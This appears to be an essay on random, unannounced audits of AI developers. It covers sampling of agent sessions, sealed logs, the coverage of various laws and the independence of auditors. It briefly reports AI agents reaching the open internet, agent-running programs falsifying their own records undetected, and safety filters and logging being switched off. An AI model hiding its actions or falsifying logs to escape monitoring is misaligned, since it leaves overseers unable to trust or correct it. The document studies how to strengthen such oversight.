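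The same 1% audit rate could deter a company from adopting a bad policy. If managers let agents ignore a privacy rule to finish faster, the violation would appear in thousands of sessions, and the reviewers would almost certainly see some of them. For a violation in a single session, the 1% rate deters the company only if it would lose more than 99 times what it stood to gain if caught. Penalties also influence only people's decisions, and an agent may do something that nobody at the company chose.

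Sampling can't stop a harmful act, because the agent has already deleted the files or sent the message by the time anyone reads the session. Stopping the act requires a check before the agent acts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI had used a model to review tens of millions of its internal coding sessions and had escalated about 1,000 to people. It reviewed the sessions after they ended, and checking actions beforehand was still a goal in March 2026.

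Finding a single act, even afterwards, requires searching every transcript. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had reached the open internet. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and the company did not discover one January incident until August. A 1% random sample would have included nearly five million transcripts and still had a 99% chance of missing any particular one. A laboratory that wants to catch rare acts therefore needs software that scans every session. It can then use a random sample to learn what kinds of behavior the software misses.

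### Sessions missing from the records

A seal can't show that records are true or complete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 programs that run AI agents. These programs pass messages between the model and its tools, and they also write the record of what happened. None of them kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program. When the researchers made one program falsify its own records in 28 runs, its seals still passed every check.

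Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, rejects some of a model's replies and leaves them out of the record. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. When Dai and colleagues altered records in one place and gave each to three people, a majority of the three noticed only 37% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered records. Comparing the program's log with a second log kept outside the program exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

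An auditor should therefore compare the developer's list of sessions with a record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a company's mail server, which logs every message an agent sends outside the company. If the server logged 500 messages and the agent's log has 480, the auditor knows before drawing a sample that 20 are missing from the agent's log.

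Training has the same gap, because a developer could seal one run and carry out another without declaring it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would hash and time-stamp all data entering and leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests logging random samples of the data that passes between chips inside the data center.

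The list an auditor samples from matters even when no records are missing. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting at Anthropic switched off safety filters on about 133 million exchanges with outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. It also switched off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers, though the raw transcripts still existed. An auditor sampling the reviewers' queue would have seen none of these exchanges, but a 1% sample of the raw transcripts would have included more than a million.

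### Private conversations and trade secrets

Agent sessions can contain medical details, passwords or another company's code, so a laboratory can't simply hand a random sample to an outsider. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside partners, including the AI evaluation group METR, study samples of how people used its models. It left out customers on its Team and Enterprise plans and those who connect through its programming interface, and its staff reviewed every output before sharing it. These precautions are understandable, but they meant that the company being studied decided what the partners could see, and a sample that excludes business customers can't show how agents behave at those businesses.

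Developers can delete private content without breaking the seal if the chain of hashes covers a fingerprint of each session's content instead of the content itself, as in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do. Outsiders can still confirm that no entry has disappeared. But nobody can judge an erased session, so the developer has to keep the content until the draw and any repeat review are over.

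Replaying training exposes even more. ReplayAudit gives the auditor the model's weights and training data, and OVIG offers no privacy during an audit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating the work in a data center that both sides trust, which would report only whether the results matched. This might require new hardware or very strict security. Zero-knowledge proofs would not reveal the records to anyone, but they are slow. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step, while replaying a step took them about 3.6 seconds in a different setup.

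Companies usually compromise by letting one outside reviewer see the confidential material. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a confidential document with some of the evidence behind its February 2026 risk report. The public could read METR's conclusions but not that evidence. A public draw would improve on this because outsiders could at least check that what the reviewer saw was selected at random, not by the company.

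### The cost of judging a sample

If a person needs ten minutes to judge a session, judging 10,000 sessions would take about 1,670 hours, or ten people working full time for a month. A laboratory would probably let software judge them all and have people check some of its verdicts. *Soei* (2026) did this with a program that decides whether coding agents had tested their own work. For each version of the program, the lead author read random samples of 30 cases and used the errors to correct the program's overall estimate. Some of the errors turned out to be the lead author's own, such as not recognizing an unusual kind of test.

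Suppose the software flags 200 of the 10,000 sessions. People check 30 of these and find that 24 are real violations, which suggests about 160 in all. They also check 300 of the 9,800 sessions that the software passed and find three violations. That suggests another 98, though the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 280. The best estimate is therefore 258 violations, well above the 200 flagged. Reading the 330 sessions takes 55 hours. Checking only flagged sessions would have lowered the estimate from 200 to about 160 instead of raising it.

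The laboratory may be tempted to use its own model as the judge. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an auditor that shares a vendor or a tool with the company it audits tends to miss the same faults as the company. Reading more of the sessions that the model flagged wouldn't help find those faults, so human reviewers should spend most of their time on sessions that it passed.

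## Which AI audit rules could carry such a promise today?

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws and agreements commits an auditor to a random audit rate. Only Illinois requires regular outside audits, and only the European Union gives officials a clear right to arrive unannounced.

| Regime | Who audits | How often | Unannounced visits | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A third party hired by the developer | Every year from 2028 | No provision | The state and the public, from a redacted report |
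| New York RAISE Act | No required auditor | No audits | No provision | The state, from developers' reports |
| California SB 53 | No required auditor | No audits | No provision | The state, from developers' reports |
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | When they see a reason | Allowed for some AI products | Mainly the authorities themselves |
| White House Accord | An auditor hired by the developer | Only the hiring has a deadline | Not among the commitments | The developer's board |

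### Illinois, California and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state.

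The Act doesn't provide for surprise visits, but it doesn't rule them out. A developer and its auditor could agree to random visits in their contract, on top of the yearly audit. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods, so the auditor could publish its audit rate and proofs there. It shouldn't leave them in its working papers, because the Act exempts working papers that reach the state from freedom-of-information requests.

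*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that California and New York use the same revenue threshold but require no audit. Both states require developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees Illinois's audits as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

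*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, describes a division of labor in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. The report's summary urges California to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" but doesn't specify how often anyone should check.

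California's AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered firms from auditing AI, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California could make a published audit rate a condition of registration, although nothing suggests that it plans to.

### Europe's power to arrive unannounced

Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. But it must send the developer a request that gives its reasons, and it can use this power only if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating serious risks across the EU. A routine weekly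 draw would fit these conditions badly.

The AI Act gives the AI Office broader powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as many chatbot makers do. For these systems, the Office has the same powers as market surveillance authorities, which check goods on sale and can make unannounced on-site inspections under EU product law.

Two obstacles remain. Under the product law, authorities must choose their checks according to risk, so the Office would have to justify a minimum rate of random audits as part of a risk-based plan. The largest developers also have most of their staff and servers in the United States, where EU officials can't enter an office without permission. The AI Act allows remote inspections, which would work for checking sealed logs but not for inspecting a server room.

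The EU can also impose much larger fines. If an auditor visits 10% of the time and catches any violation when it does, a fine deters only violations worth less than a ninth of the fine. Illinois's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so even the higher fine deters only violations worth up to about $333,000. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, enough to deter violations worth up to about €67 million. Lost customers and bad publicity would add to the deterrent in both places, but regulators rarely impose the maximum fine.

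### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (The Hitavada, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "multiple layers" of oversight, starting with internal risk reviews and extending to outside auditors, whose reports the boards would review independently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms more critically as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

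The companies have since agreed that by December 31, 2026, each will form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

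The accord also doesn't specify who counts as an auditor. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, the head of an assessment firm complains that it doesn't define what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. An auditor's promise about future audits means little if its client can hire a less strict firm next year.

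### Evaluators inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, would instead make the largest developers hire licensed private auditors that report to federal overseers, but neither proposal is law.

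The US government already tests some models by agreement. In May 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These tests can show what a model is capable of, but not whether its developer keeps its logs switched on.

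Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings, though the company could redact sensitive material. Krywko collected several objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that evaluators who share an office and go for drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticize them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" and expected redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

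A random draw would complement embedded evaluators. Because they already have badges and logins, they could begin a randomly selected audit within minutes, before an engineer could restore a missing log. The draw would also determine when they had to look closely, even at a team they had come to like. It wouldn't make them more willing to report what they found, so someone from outside would still need to repeat some of their audits.

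### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results. A developer can still drop an auditor after a critical report, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to soften its findings.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the same flaw in a broader group of proposals, under which governments license private bodies to certify developers. Supporters of these proposals argue that private experts understand AI better than any agency and can keep standards current, and that competition disciplines the private bodies. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five such bodies, and Virginia is studying the idea. The essay argues that competition for clients may reward leniency. It instead proposes compulsory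 liability insurance, under which insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged a developer's risks.

The Gujarat experiment supports the worry about payment, since auditors there became far more honest under a package of reforms that included pay from a central fund. Insurance would give the insurer a financial reason to keep checking after years without a claim. But an insurer can't lose more than the policy limit, so it has less reason to look for disasters that would cost far more than that.

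Brundage and colleagues recommend a middle course: standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. This body would be well placed to assign auditors for several years at a time and enforce a promised audit rate.

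### What auditing proposals recommend about timing

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change quickly. They recommend periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after major changes, and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. They don't set a random audit rate in their executive summary.

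*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares annual, quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits. More frequent audits stay relevant but disrupt development. Tests of a model's capabilities go out of date quickly and can delay its release. Audits of logging, access controls and monitoring stay valid for longer and usually don't delay a release. A developer could also switch these controls back on before an announced visit, so they are the best subject for random audits.

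Gomez and colleagues describe an approach in which the head of internal audit proposes a plan based on the company's risks and the board approves it. Random audits can supplement this plan but can't replace the review of a major release. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that such releases come about every 110 days. If the chance of a random audit were 10% each week, a developer would have about a 19% chance of no random audit between one release and the next.

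### An outside auditor with a published key

The first way to add the promise is for a regulator or accredited auditor to run the draw for all six developers. It would publish its 10% weekly rate and the public half of its key before the year begins. Every three months it would publish 78 proofs, one per developer for each of the 13 weeks, with a list of completed visits.

Quarterly publication gives the auditor time to finish an audit before announcing it, but a skipped visit could go unnoticed for up to three months. The auditor could avoid most of this delay by giving each week's proofs to a court or oversight body the following Sunday.

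The auditor would need a legal right to enter without notice. A US regulator would probably need a new statute for this, while a private auditor could get the right by contract. In the EU, the AI Office could start with the products it can already inspect. A contract should define what counts as refusing entry, since a developer could otherwise keep inspectors in reception while it checked their papers.

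If each of six developers has a 10% chance of being audited each week, the auditor will carry out about 31 audits a year. Suppose each audit takes four people three days at the developer, and the same time again to prepare and write up the visit. That is 24 working days of staff time per audit and about 750 a year, or three or four full-time employees. But two or more developers will be drawn in about six weeks of the year, so the auditor needs two teams on call and a reserve for the occasional week with three.

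If the auditor spent the same 750 days on one audit per developer, each audit could take 125 days. That would be enough time to interview staff and trace how managers reached their safety decisions, which a team visiting for three days can't do properly. In Illinois, the compulsory yearly audit could provide this depth, and the random visits could check a few essential controls during the rest of the year.

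The list of controls has to be short. In the running example, a 10% audit rate deters violations only if an audit catches a violation more than 80% of the time. If each visit covered just one of four topics, chosen at random, the chance that auditors examine any one topic in a given week would fall to 2.5%, below the 8% deterrence threshold. Every visit should therefore cover the same essentials, such as whether logs are complete and who has access to unreleased models. Auditors can add one randomly chosen topic if they have time.

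### A developer that binds its own reviewers

A developer could also make the promise about audits by its internal reviewers and let an outsider, such as a university or its external auditor, hold the secret key. Each Sunday the outsider would calculate whether an audit was due. If so, it would tell the head of internal audit only on the morning of the visit, so that nobody inside the company could warn colleagues the night before.

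The developer needs no new legal power to audit itself, and existing law could help make the promise binding. California can already fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, and Illinois will be able to from 2028. If the framework included the 10% rate, skipping a randomly selected audit would violate it. A fine of up to $1 million far exceeds the cost of a 24-day audit, so it could deter a company that only wanted to save effort, but it would do little to deter one with something valuable to hide.

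The company could still change its framework. In Illinois it would have to publish the change and its reasons, but only within 30 days, so it could cut its audit rate four weeks before telling anyone. A fixed-term contract with the outsider would help, because the outsider would keep ordering audits at the old rate and publishing its proofs, and everyone would see that the company had stopped following the outsider's orders.

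The White House deadlines are a convenient place to start. By December 31, each company should have an internal team that could carry out the audits and an external auditor that could hold the key. The minimum standards due in January could include the audit rate, and the board committee could review any missed audits.

| | Outside auditor | Internal reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute or contract with a right of entry | Company policy, enforceable through its published framework |
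| Audits a year at 10% a week | About 31 for six developers | About 5 for each developer |
| Staff time a year | About 750 working days | About 125 working days for each developer |
| Access needed | Vetted inspectors, logins and interviews | Already in place, and the key holder sees no secrets |
| Main weakness | Slow to set up | Reviewers work for the company they audit |

The outsider would know which audits were due but not whether they were done well. Illinois's yearly auditor could help check their quality, because the law requires it to assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor could compare the outsider's orders with the reviewers' sealed records and repeat a few of the audits. Gomez and colleagues also describe a mixed model, in which outside specialists work under an internal head of audit. They would make it harder for managers to influence the result.

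### Are there enough auditors, and enough developers?

Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role. Illinois and the White House Accord will soon compete for the same people. Random visits with a narrow scope would need fewer of these experts, since Gomez and colleagues note that ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the checking of logs and access controls. But an auditor that can't staff 31 good visits should promise to cover fewer developers or make fewer visits, and say so openly.

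Security requirements make surprise audits harder. AI companies have good reason to keep strangers away from unreleased models, and government work may require inspectors with a security clearance. An auditor can have its whole team vetted before the year begins and agree in advance on rules for reading files on site. Short-notice inspections are possible at sensitive sites, since operators of uranium enrichment plants accept inspectors in their centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. But if only a handful of people have clearance, a developer may be able to guess where they are going by noticing where they are absent.

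The visits would also be disruptive. Each developer would have inspectors in the building for about 16 days a year, or 6% of working days, and sometimes in the week of a major launch. Developers would probably ask for an exemption before launches. An auditor should refuse, because an exempt company would know it was safe from inspection just when it was most tempted to cut corners. The auditor can limit the disruption by working mainly from logs and interviewing only a few people.

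Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research lab Transluce, had a different doubt. He told Krywko that sampling random AI interactions for people to review "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". He is right, and random visits have the same limit because inspectors mostly check compliance with known rules. Discovering new dangers requires researchers who test models in ways nobody has tried. An auditor that spent its whole budget on random visits would neglect that work.

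The small number of developers is harder to deal with. An auditor with only six clients loses a sixth of its income if one leaves, and its inspectors will soon know the people they inspect. Weekly draws and published proofs prevent the auditor from quietly sparing a favorite, but they don't make it financially independent. Illinois's law contains part of a solution, since it makes large developers share the state's costs of administering the Act. If legislators extended that levy to the audits, a developer could no longer stop paying an auditor it disliked.
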